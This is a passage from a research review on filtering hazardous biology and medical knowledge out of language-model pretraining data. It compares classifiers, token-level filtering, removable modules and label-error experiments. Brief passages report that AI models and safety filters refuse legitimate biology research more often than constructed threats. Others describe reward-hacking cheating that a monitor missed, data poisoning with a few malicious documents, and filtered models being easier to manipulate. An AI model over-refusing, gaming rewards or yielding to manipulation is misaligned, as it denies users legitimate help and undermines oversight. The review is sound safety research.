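This test was probably easier than filtering real data. MMLU's science questions are mostly at school or undergraduate level, while WMDP's are about specialist topics. A classifier could do well just by distinguishing textbook science from expert science, which would not help it with the harder task of distinguishing a hazardous virology paper from a harmless one. The best-performing classifier was also the model that had generated the documents, which may have given it an advantage.

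F1 scores are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test documents were harmful. Chen and colleagues report neither this share nor separate figures for precision and recall. Suppose half were harmful and the small model had a precision and recall of 94%. It would have flagged 6% of the harmless documents. On a corpus where 0.1% of documents are harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 1.5% and an F1 score of 0.03. The filter may have done much better on the real data, because the researchers could set a higher threshold there.

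They also read some of the samples the classifier had flagged as harmful, and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This makes a precision as low as 1.5% unlikely, although they don't say how many samples they read. Reading only flagged documents can't show which harmful documents the classifier missed.

The large model's better test score did not lead to better filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that harm is too nuanced to define in written rules, and that a model can learn it better from examples.

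### Labels for individual tokens

Rathi and Radford wanted a classifier that could judge single tokens, for which labels are much harder to find than for whole documents. Their models were too small to test meaningfully for dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford got their labels from the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used an existing sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another decided whether the description was medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.

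They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above the mean. They then labelled its neighbours as medical if at least one medical feature was active on them, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing. The second step captures whole phrases, so all three words in "insert the catheter" count as medical, not just "catheter".

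This method takes too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier combines two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards. Context from both sides of a word helps determine, for example, whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. The classifier's F1 score on web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one built in the same way on ModernBERT-Large.

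The document-level filter used a similar classifier, trained on labels from a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged each document as a whole. This classifier had an F1 score of 0.941.

The two scores measure agreement with different labels, and one counts documents while the other counts tokens, so they don't show that document-level filtering is more accurate. *DETER* (2026), a study of a method that trains a model against target documents instead of deleting them, also uses medicine as its target. In a sample of documents like those its classifier ranked as most medical, the token labels marked only 71% of the tokens as medical. A document-level test would count removing each of these documents as a correct decision, but a token-level test would count the other 29% of the tokens as false positives. When Rathi and Radford trained models on the filtered data, token-level filtering did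 less damage to biology knowledge than document-level filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge.

### The same subject, with very different scores

The document classifier in *DETER* also targeted medicine, but its F1 score was only 0.78. It was still very good at ranking documents, and would score a random medical document above a random non-medical one 98% of the time.

Part of the difference from Rathi and Radford's 0.941 may come from the share of medical documents in each test. At a stricter threshold, the *DETER* classifier had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51, and the documents above that threshold made up 5% of the corpus's tokens. If the test documents resembled the corpus, about 9% of the corpus was medical (5% × 0.94 ÷ 0.51). A classifier with a precision and recall of 0.78 at that share would, with the same error rates, have an F1 score of about 0.87 on a test that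 was half medical. The two studies also used different classifiers and labels, so this may not explain the whole gap.

The stricter threshold left about half of the medical documents out of the set that the researchers trained against. They accepted this because each harmless document in that set would make the model worse at something they wanted it to do well.

Classifiers with similar test scores can also make different mistakes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a small and a large classifier for finding useful factual documents, both trained on several hundred thousand documents labelled by a large language model. These were quality filters, but safety filters can have the same problem. The two classifiers had similar test scores but ranked documents quite differently. When the developers added back documents that the large classifier had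 scored above 0.8, the language model trained on the data improved on benchmarks. They concluded that the small classifier had been rejecting valuable data.

They also checked what had happened to the useful pages among a search's top five results. Of these, 35% had survived the selection process, 24% had been in the raw data but were removed, and 41% had never been in the raw data. So the selection process had removed about two in five of the useful pages in the raw data.

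### Unfamiliar text and unreliable labels

A test only measures errors on the kinds of text it contains. O'Brien and colleagues warn that hazardous knowledge could also appear in news articles, lectures or exam questions, and that a classifier trained on papers may not recognise it there. Their machine-written rewrites cover these formats but not others, such as forum posts or patents, and a rewrite in the form of a lecture may differ from a real lecture.

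They also trained their classifier only on English text. They suspect this caused some of the false positives in one data source, which contains many translation exercises. English test documents would not have revealed the problem.

Rathi and Radford's results are more encouraging about unfamiliar formats. About three quarters of their training documents were academic papers, but both of their classifiers did better on a test set made up entirely of web pages than on a validation set with the same mixture as the training data. The token-level F1 score was 0.894 on the web pages and 0.856 on the mixture, and the document-level scores were 0.941 and 0.922. However, the web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, which probably resemble academic writing more than most of the web does.

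Labels can be wrong too. When the model used by O'Brien and colleagues rewrote a target paper as an exam, the exam kept the paper's label even if it had lost all the sensitive detail. Rewrites make up about two thirds of the target documents in their second test set. If the filter passes a rewrite that contains nothing hazardous, the test wrongly counts a false negative.

Rathi and Radford describe their token labels as noisy in systematic ways, and say that a good classifier should not agree with them perfectly. Their best classifier disagreed with the labels on 11% of tokens. Some of those disagreements must come from wrong labels, but the 11% figure doesn't show how many. If 5% of the labels in a test were wrong, a perfect classifier would appear to have a 5% error rate, while one that had learned to reproduce the wrong labels would appear to make no errors.

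They also tested how well classifiers perform when trained on poor labels, by training a weak classifier, having it label new text, and training a stronger classifier on that text. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one at the token level but did worse at the document level. This is a reason to worry more about label quality for document-level filters, the kind that O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used.

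All three teams used language models for at least some of their labels or test documents. If the models misjudge a subject in the same way the filter does, the test will not detect the error.

### Newer tests with harmless biology

Several benchmarks from 2026 include harmless cases that are hard to classify, which the filter tests mostly lack. These benchmarks use requests to AI systems instead of training documents, so their error rates do not transfer to pretraining filters. However, they show how badly safeguards can handle legitimate biology requests.

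*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 107 tasks from across the life sciences, some legitimate research and others constructed threats. When given these tasks as ordinary requests, AI models refused the legitimate research more often than the threats. In most setups, the majority of refusals came from the provider's safety filter rather than the model's own reasoning.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 141 prompts in groups of three. The prompts in each group frame the task in the same way, but the biology is benign, borderline or dual-use, so a model can't do well just by reacting to the type of request. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

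Weidener and colleagues measured how well models separated levels of risk using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better than them at detecting dual-use prompts.

Results for a specialised classifier look much better. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes one trained on 300 requests to design toxins and 300 to design harmless proteins. On separate test prompts, it blocked 624 of 631 hazardous requests and gave 97.7% of 300 harmless ones a score below 0.1. The researchers argue that the remaining errors are inherent to classifying text, because a single prompt does not always reveal the user's intent. A few errors by one classifier are weak evidence for this claim, though it may be true. The test was also narrow, because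 every request was about designing a protein.

*BioTIER* (2026), another refusal benchmark, most closely matches the decision a pretraining filter makes. It separates a small set of catastrophic-risk topics, which it recommends that developers exclude from training data, from a broad set of related biology that poses no direct risk. The second set includes "close-to-boundary" questions, which ask for harmless or widely known information about risky subjects. A filter's false positives are probably concentrated in documents with this kind of information, but neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a separate error rate for them.

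## Language models trained on filtered data

Tests on labelled documents measure a filter's errors, but a developer also needs to know how those errors affect the model. Researchers study this by training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, keeping everything else the same, and giving them the same tests. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford all did this. Each team's filtered models performed worse than unfiltered models on the target subject and about as well on most other tests. The reported effects range from a few percentage points to a factor of 7,000, mostly because the teams measured different things.

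### Five filter settings on one corpus

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion of web text in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. The models had the same design and training settings, so the data was the only planned difference between them.

The researchers chose the filter separately for the two stages. In the table, "blocklist" means the filter removed every document with at least two listed terms. A number means the classifier scored those documents and the filter removed only the ones above that number. Random guessing gives 25% on both versions of WMDP-Bio.

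| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Removed in pretraining | Removed in annealing | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Blocklist | 0.0105 | 8.42% | 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| 0.0105 | 0.0105 | Not given | 4.96% | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
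| 0.0105 | Blocklist | Not given | 9.36% | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% |

The four stricter filter settings reduced the model's accuracy to about chance when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, these settings removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance.

The table is not enough to determine which of those four settings is best. The version with visible options has 868 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about 3 points, and the four scores lie within 3 points of each other. There is also only one model per setting, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated a run. Their results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, suggest that the variation could be large. The test has little to do with biology, yet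 scores ranged from 46.9% to 54.1% with no obvious relation to how much text the filter had removed.

MMLU has many more questions, so its margin of error is below one percentage point. The two models whose annealing data was filtered with the blocklist alone had the lowest MMLU scores, 43.16% and 43.21%. Using the blocklist alone in pretraining did not cause a similar drop. This pattern would be consistent with harm from false positives, because scientific papers made up about 23% of the annealing data and the blocklist wrongly flags many ordinary biology papers. However, MMLU also covers virology and medical genetics, so part of the drop may come from losing knowledge that the filter was supposed to remove.

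### Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5

The paper lists a model trained with the 0.5 threshold but omits its scores from the results. Those scores are on EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* web page, which accompanies the published models. The higher threshold applied in both stages.

Compared with the model filtered at 0.0105 in both stages, the WMDP-Bio score rose by 2.8 points with the options shown and by 3.6 points with them hidden. MMLU rose by only 0.2 points. Neither WMDP-Bio increase is far outside the margin of error, but the score rose in both formats. Documents that scored between 0.0105 and 0.5 probably taught the model something about the target subject, even though they count as harmless at a threshold of 0.5.

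The lower threshold looks better on these figures, since it removed more of the target knowledge and barely reduced the MMLU score. But the figures do not include a separate score for harmless virology, where the lower threshold would do the most damage.

The higher threshold removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents, but the model still lost about 60% of its advantage over random guessing when the answer options were hidden and 28% when they were shown. The fairly small set of documents that the classifier scored highest seems to contain much of what the test measures.

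### What replaced the removed text

O'Brien and colleagues made up for the text that the filter removed from pretraining by training the filtered models on some of the remaining documents a second time. In annealing, where they used the classifier, they replaced the removed text with documents that the classifier had cleared.

They had deliberately included a lot of science in the annealing data so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio and be a strong baseline. Without the refill, a filtered model would have learned from less science overall, and its lower score could have come from that rather than from the missing target documents.

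The refill makes some comparisons harder to interpret. Among the models pretrained on data filtered only by the blocklist, switching from the blocklist to the classifier in annealing raised the MMLU score from 43.21% to 44.82%. The classifier removed fewer harmless documents, but the refill also added biology text, so the 1.6-point gain can't be attributed to fewer false positives alone. The refill may also have added leakage. Every document in it had at least two blocklist terms, and any hazardous ones were documents the classifier had missed. The refilled model scored 2.3 points higher with hidden options, although a difference of that size could be chance.

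Chen and colleagues instead drew on a larger pool, and their filtered data probably contained slightly less science than their unfiltered data. This is a tougher test of collateral damage, and closer to what would happen if a developer filtered a corpus without making a special effort to replace the lost biology.

### Correct answers without the knowledge

Models can get many WMDP-Bio questions right by using guessing strategies, such as choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore based their main results on the trimmed version of the test, which drops the questions most vulnerable to such guessing. The three language models they used to find those questions scored between 50% and 55% on the full test when shown only the answer options.

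The model with the strictest filter scored 39.9% on the full test and 34.7% on the trimmed one.

The unfiltered model scored 73.3% on the dropped questions and the strictly filtered model 49.1%. Choosing the longest answer would work equally well for both models, so the gap suggests that knowing some biology also helped, perhaps because a knowledgeable model can recognise which option is a true statement. Dropping these questions made little difference to the main result for the strictest filter, which removed 46% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the full test and 47% on the shorter one.

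The filtered models scored at about chance with the options hidden, but around ten points above it with the options shown. They may have kept some knowledge that they could use only when they saw the options, or they may have guessed well without such knowledge. EleutherAI's published scores support the second explanation. Annealing raised the unfiltered model's score from 38.3% to 43.0% with the options shown, but left it at about 36% with the options hidden. The annealing data contained many question-and-answer exercises, which probably taught the model more about taking multiple-choice tests than about biology.

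A failed experiment also shows that these scores can rise without new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the target papers to make the biology wrong, then mixed the rewritten papers into a filtered model's annealing data. They expected this to lower the filtered model's scores further, but the scores often rose. They suspect that text with biology vocabulary, even when false, helped the model exploit patterns in the test.

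They also checked for the opposite problem, in which the filter removes so many quiz-like documents that the filtered model does not understand the multiple-choice format. They gave one filtered and one unfiltered model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's lower score.

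### A drop of 2.9 points, or of a third

Chen and colleagues targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and say only that the models in their main result were of medium size. At a threshold of 0.939, the score on hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of each score that is above the 25% a model would get by guessing:

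relative score = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing and lost one third.

Subtracting the chance score is reasonable, since a model with no relevant knowledge should count as zero. Without the subtraction, the same drop would be a 9% reduction, which understates the filter's effect. But because the unfiltered model is only 8.7 points above chance, small errors in either score change the percentage a lot. If the margins of 0.4 are standard errors, the reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%.

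By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' filters achieved reductions of 28% to 50% with the options shown. This doesn't prove that their filters were better, because the two teams used different questions, target subjects and training data.

Chen and colleagues also trained models at other thresholds and plotted a trade-off curve. Each point on the curve represents one threshold and shows the model's relative scores on hazardous questions and on a harmless test. A good filter lowers the first score while keeping the second near 1. The five harmless tests were MMLU, the chemistry and biology questions within MMLU, mathematics, prose and computer code.

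Prose and code have no correct answers to count, so the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. They divided the filtered model's perplexity by the unfiltered model's and subtracted the result from 2 to get a relative score. If filtering raised perplexity by 5%, the relative score would be 2 − 1.05 = 0.95.

Filtering did not appear to lower scores on four of the five tests. The mathematics results were noisier, with filtered models doing better at some thresholds and worse at others. There is no obvious reason for a weapons filter to improve mathematics scores, so these differences are probably random, and the other curves may contain some random variation too. The researchers also seem to have chosen the 0.939 threshold after seeing the test scores, which tends to favour thresholds that scored well by chance.

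Overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target, where false positives should do the most damage. Chen and colleagues therefore used the chemistry and biology curve to compare filters.

### A better classifier that made a worse filter

Surprisingly, the filter in that comparison did not reduce hazardous knowledge at all when it used the highest-scoring classifier as a second step. Chen and colleagues suspect that their machine-written test documents were unrealistic.

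If the second step only reviewed documents that the first had flagged, it may also have lowered recall, which would weaken the filter's effect on the model. Lower recall would not explain why the filtered model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained without a filter, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

Rathi and Radford found, as one would normally expect, that classifiers that did better in tests also made better filters. They filtered the same corpus with several classifiers of different quality and set each one to remove exactly 20% of the tokens. This gave a cleaner comparison, because no filter could do better just by removing more text. Their test documents came from the same web collection as their training data, which supports the idea that unrealistic test documents misled Chen and colleagues.

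### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medicine from the training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology. Their definition of medicine followed the topics in medical exams. It included virology, immunology and human physiology, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or the care of pregnant women.

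Most comparisons used the models' loss on medical and biological papers. Loss, like perplexity, is higher when a model predicts text less well. A good filter should raise the loss on medical papers without changing the loss on biological ones.

In one experiment, a document-level filter and a token-level filter were each set to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and a model with 521 million parameters was trained at each setting. Whenever a model trained on document-filtered data and one trained on token-filtered data had the same loss on medicine, the token-filtered one had a lower loss on biology.

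This happens because most documents are mixed. Only about 23% of the documents in the corpus contained no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing those documents would delete about as much harmless text as medical text, and would leave all the medical phrases in the remaining documents. Catching those phrases with a document-level filter would require a lower threshold, which would delete many more mostly harmless pages. A token-level filter would remove the clinical phrases from the health department's measles page but keep the opening hours, the statistics and most of the explanation of how the outbreak spread.

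The researchers tried two versions of token-level filtering. In one, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never sees them. The second version removes the medical content more thoroughly but leaves gaps in the sentences around it.

### What a slowdown of 7,000 times means

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a "compute slowdown". They took the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A slowdown of 30 times means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The slowdown was more than 7,000 times for the largest model trained with blank markers, compared with about 30 times for document-level filtering.

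The 7,000 figure is probably rough. For models trained the way the researchers trained theirs, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so their smallest model used about 900 times less compute than their largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown is far outside that range, and they seem to have extended the trend line to get it. The ranking of the two methods is more reliable, since token-level filtering had the larger slowdown at every model size they tried.

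A large slowdown also does not make a model thousands of times less useful. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind of filter scored around chance. The difference was clearer when the models had to write their own answers to common health questions. A language model acting as judge scored the token-filtered models' answers about ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's, and the document-level filter had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause, while one of the token-filtered models gave bullying, peer pressure and social media.

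Token-level filtering made the models slightly worse at MMLU biology questions but did not affect their performance in other science subjects or the humanities. More aggressive thresholds made the filter more selective in one sense, since larger models could lose most of their medical knowledge and still learn other subjects from the remaining data. But every increase in the share of data removed also made the models somewhat worse at predicting non-medical text.

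The filter became about ten times less effective when the researchers left the first 40% of training unfiltered. A developer who filtered only the annealing data would therefore probably lose much of the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, because every filtered model in their comparison had a filter in both stages.

### Small models and narrow tests

Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, which is encouraging for developers who train much larger ones, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, calls their study the most relevant work on how model size affects filtering. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that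 a filter misses.

The larger models that O'Brien and colleagues trained were also weak by current standards. Their unfiltered model scored 43% on the trimmed WMDP-Bio questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model of similar size, scored 65%. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of training, since they stopped once their unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full test. A filter that keeps such a model near chance might not do the same for a model trained on many times more text, even if the share of hazardous documents were the same.

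Medicine may also be easier to filter out than weapons knowledge. It is broad and fills a large part of an educational corpus, so a few missed pages add little to what a model could learn from all the others. Hazardous biology is much rarer, and one missed document could contain a fact that appears nowhere else. Rathi and Radford's results are therefore better evidence about how filtering affects knowledge of neighbouring subjects than about how much hazardous material a weapons filter can safely miss.

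The multiple-choice tests also measure only factual knowledge, not practical ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use hazardous information that someone supplies in the prompt. The effect of filtering withstands later training better than post-training safeguards do, but not indefinitely.

These experiments are expensive to repeat. O'Brien and colleagues' computing contract for their pretraining runs cost $476,000, which helps explain why they trained so few models. The best-supported finding is the large gap between filtered and unfiltered models, which all three teams found using different filters and data. The evidence for small differences between filter settings is much weaker.

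### Why filtering toxic text gave different results

Experiments that removed toxic text have been less successful. Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, and a team led by a different Li from the one behind WMDP trained models on data filtered to remove toxic or otherwise harmful content, then gave them ordinary safety training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both teams found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful replies than the unfiltered ones.

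O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on two of Maini and colleagues' models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly better than the other at keeping its safe behavior after further training, and it was considerably more vulnerable to one kind of manipulative prompt.

Both earlier teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of general tendencies but not of precise knowledge. Removing toxic pages does not take away a model's ability to write insults, because it can put them together from ordinary words found throughout the corpus. But it cannot reconstruct the result of an experiment that it has never read about.

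Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation for why safety training works differently in the two cases. A model that has never learned medicine can be taught to refuse medical questions fairly easily, because it only has to detect unfamiliar words. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words, so a model needs to have seen both toxic and harmless uses to tell them apart.

Their refusal experiment partly supports this. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with blank markers refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. However, the model with the document-level filter refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. A model that is unfamiliar with a subject therefore does not necessarily learn to refuse only questions about that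 subject.

In a further test, small filtered models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, though they could still tell medical from non-medical text. This fits the explanation, but it also means a developer might struggle to teach a filtered model to refuse questions about one medical field and answer questions about another.

The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is plausible but still a hypothesis. The experiments on toxic text used different models, filters and tests from the experiments on biology, and any of these could explain part of the difference in results. If the distinction is right, errors in filtering toxic text have different consequences from errors in filtering biology. Some of the toxic pages that a filter misses may help a model learn what to avoid, and correctly removing a toxic page can make the model less safe.

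## Training experiments with deliberately mislabelled data

Nobody knows the true error rates of the filters in the previous section on their own corpora, so those experiments can't show how much a missed document matters. A few teams have studied this by introducing errors on purpose. Missing even a small share of the target text made filtering considerably less effective. But their models were small, and most of the errors were random, unlike those of a real classifier.

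### Random label flips

Rathi and Radford took the output of their best token classifier and flipped each label with a fixed probability, which put some medical tokens back into training and took some harmless ones out. They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each flip rate. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so flipping a share r of its labels gives

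error rate = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

The compute slowdown fell steeply over the first few percentage points of added error, then levelled off. It roughly followed a power law, so a rise in the error rate from 11% to 22% would cut the slowdown by the same factor as a rise from 22% to 44%. The curve has to level off eventually, because at a 50% error rate the filter removes tokens at random and has no effect.

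Errors in the labels a classifier learns from seem to matter less than errors in its output. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on crude labels, which marked every token in a medical document or sentence as medical. The resulting filters were only marginally worse, although the gap grew with model size.

The proposed remedy for a poor classifier is to lower the threshold until the filter catches nearly all the medical text, and to train a larger model. This is based on the threshold tests described earlier, in which lower thresholds helped larger models lose medical knowledge selectively but also made them somewhat worse on non-medical text.

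These tests used the best classifier with its labels intact, so they are only indirect evidence about poor classifiers. Lowering the threshold catches only the missed documents that scored just below the old one. If a classifier gives a hazardous forum post a score near zero because its training data contained no forum posts, no usable threshold will remove the post. The remedy also relies on large models learning well from small amounts of text, and the same ability would help them learn from the medical text that the filter missed.

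### Spanish stories that the filter missed

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, built a corpus in which they knew the correct label for every document. They had a language model translate a collection of simple children's stories from English into Spanish, then trained models with 64 million parameters on both versions. Spanish was the target domain, and they set the exact false negative rate by leaving a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

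Plain filtering quickly lost its effect when Spanish stories got through. Even a few lowered the model's loss on Spanish text, and a filter that missed 1% of them, or about 7 million tokens, did noticeably worse than a perfect one.

The target may explain part of this. Children's stories reuse the same words and grammar, so a model can learn much of their language from a small sample. This is probably less true of technical papers.

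### Storing the knowledge in a removable part

Shilov and colleagues used the same stories to test an alternative to deleting flagged text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units for the target domain. Flagged text updates only this reserved part. When the model trains on text known to be harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes what they stored.

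A missed Spanish story counts as "other text" and can update any part of the network, but most of what the network learns from it seems to end up in the reserved part, which already specialises in Spanish. Researchers call this absorption. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the final model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. To match this, a plain filter could miss at most about 0.13% of the Spanish text.

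The evidence that absorption explains the results is incomplete. As expected, Spanish text changed the reserved part much more than English text did, but it also changed the rest of the network almost as much as English did. Shilov and colleagues accept that the size of the updates does not fully explain their results. Their method also had an advantage over plain filtering because it could use a set of English stories with guaranteed correct labels, which made up a quarter of the total in the main tests.

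They then varied the false positive and false negative rates together. When recall was below 100%, the removable part removed Spanish better than plain filtering did for most combinations of the two rates, especially when recall was between 40% and 80%. It usually preserved English less well, most clearly when the classifier was accurate. The method is therefore most useful to a developer whose classifier is poor.

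*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In one experiment, only half of the training data for models with 800 million parameters was labelled. Plain filtering treated everything unlabelled as harmless, and the filtered models ended up as good at predicting text on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. With removable modules, the figure was 60%, which is a clear improvement, but the models still learned a good deal about those subjects.

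### Narrow and broad filters on Wikipedia

To test their method on more natural errors, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers used the highest-scoring topic as the label. An article on measles would probably be labelled medicine, even though it contains plenty of biology.

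The narrow filter removed only the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. The broad filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The researchers measured the damage as a compute penalty, the share of its training compute that an unfiltered model could give up and still match the filtered model. A 95% penalty equals a 20-fold slowdown.

| Test articles | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Removable part |
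|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Broadening the filter raised the penalty by one point in biology and by 60 points in the neighbouring sciences. The small gain in biology does not appear to justify the much larger penalty elsewhere, but the test may understate the broad filter's benefit. The biology test articles all had biology as their top label, so the test did not measure the effect of removing the biology in medical articles. The penalties in the last row are negative because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps as the unfiltered one, and therefore on more text about history and culture.

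Even the narrow filter caused a 7% penalty in the neighbouring sciences, although it kept all the articles labelled with those topics. Biology articles evidently help a model learn medicine, so some of this damage comes from correctly removing them. Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to cause more of this damage.

Deleting the removable part took out the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the broad filter. It also led to a penalty on general knowledge, which the paper gives as 5% in one place and 6% in others. The 99% figure for biology is rough, because the smallest model the researchers used to convert loss into compute had about a fiftieth of the largest one's compute, and a penalty that high lies slightly outside the range they measured. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the target.

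With this method, a harmless article flagged by mistake still trains the model, but only the reserved part. The model loses what it learned from the article when the developer clears that part, but the developer could keep the complete model for vetted users. In the version tested above, the complete model was of little use for this because it had learned biology badly, with an 85% penalty. A looser version reduced that penalty to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after the reserved part was cleared from 99% to 88%.

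### Training against the removed documents

False positives can do more damage when a developer also trains the model against the documents the filter removes. *DETER* used a filter to remove the documents ranked most medical, up to 20% of the corpus's text, and trained the model to predict the top 5% badly. The paper points out that a harmless document in that top 5% does harm twice, because the model doesn't learn from it and is then trained away from its contents. A missed medical document is neither removed nor trained against, and training against other documents can offset the miss only if the effect spreads to similar text.

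In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, filtering alone raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.49 compared with the unfiltered model, and filtering plus the added training raised it by 1.01. In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, the increases were 0.44 and 0.59. It is unclear how much of this came from false positives, because biology and medicine overlap and training against genuinely medical documents can also worsen performance on biology questions. The researchers did not systematically vary the quality of the classifier.

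The measure of general loss would also miss much of the damage from false positives, because it used only held-out documents that the filter would have kept. If about 9% of the corpus was medical, as estimated earlier, more than half of the text the filter removed was harmless. Separate tests on biology and other scientific papers measure only part of the damage from losing this text.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) varied both kinds of error, but in fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) rather than pretraining. Its score measured how far unwanted behavior spread beyond the situations in which the model had learned it. At the highest error rate in a test with dangerous medical advice, false negatives raised the score by 42.6 points and false positives lowered it by 9.5. This supports the view that false negatives are worse for safety, but the score does not measure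 any loss of useful abilities caused by false positives.

### Random errors and clustered errors

Real classifiers' errors tend to cluster by topic and format. A classifier trained on English scientific papers might miss most hazardous patents and wrongly flag nearly every paper on a harmless subject with similar vocabulary. Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even within a sentence. A flip might restore the word "catheter" to the training data without the words around it, whereas a real classifier would be more likely to miss the whole phrase.

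Suppose that a filter misses 5% of hazardous documents and that each hazardous fact appears in 50 documents. If the misses are random, 92% of the facts remain in at least one document, and each fact remains in 2.5 documents on average. If the misses are all on one topic, 5% of the facts might remain in all 50 of their documents while the rest disappear. A small model that needs many repetitions would probably learn more when the misses are all on one topic, but a large model that can learn a fact from one or two documents might learn nearly everything when they are random.

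False positives usually do more harm when they are clustered than when they are random, because clustered errors can remove a small subject's literature, while random errors leave every subject with most of its papers. Experiments that flip labels at random therefore probably understate the harm from false positives.

Absorption may also work less well for clustered errors. The unlabelled Spanish stories were just like the labelled ones, but a hazardous document in an unfamiliar format might not activate the reserved part as strongly. The errors in the Wikipedia experiment were more natural, but all the text was in the style of an encyclopaedia. Reinforcement learning provides some encouraging evidence. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) nearly eliminated cheating with a related method, even though its monitor never detected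 some kinds of cheating.

### Missed documents and model size

Researchers disagree about whether missed documents matter more for larger models. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate filters. They cite a 2025 data poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. For example, if 1,000 missed documents could teach a dangerous skill to a model of any size, a developer whose corpus and number of hazardous documents both grew tenfold would have to cut the false negative rate to a tenth to stay below that number.

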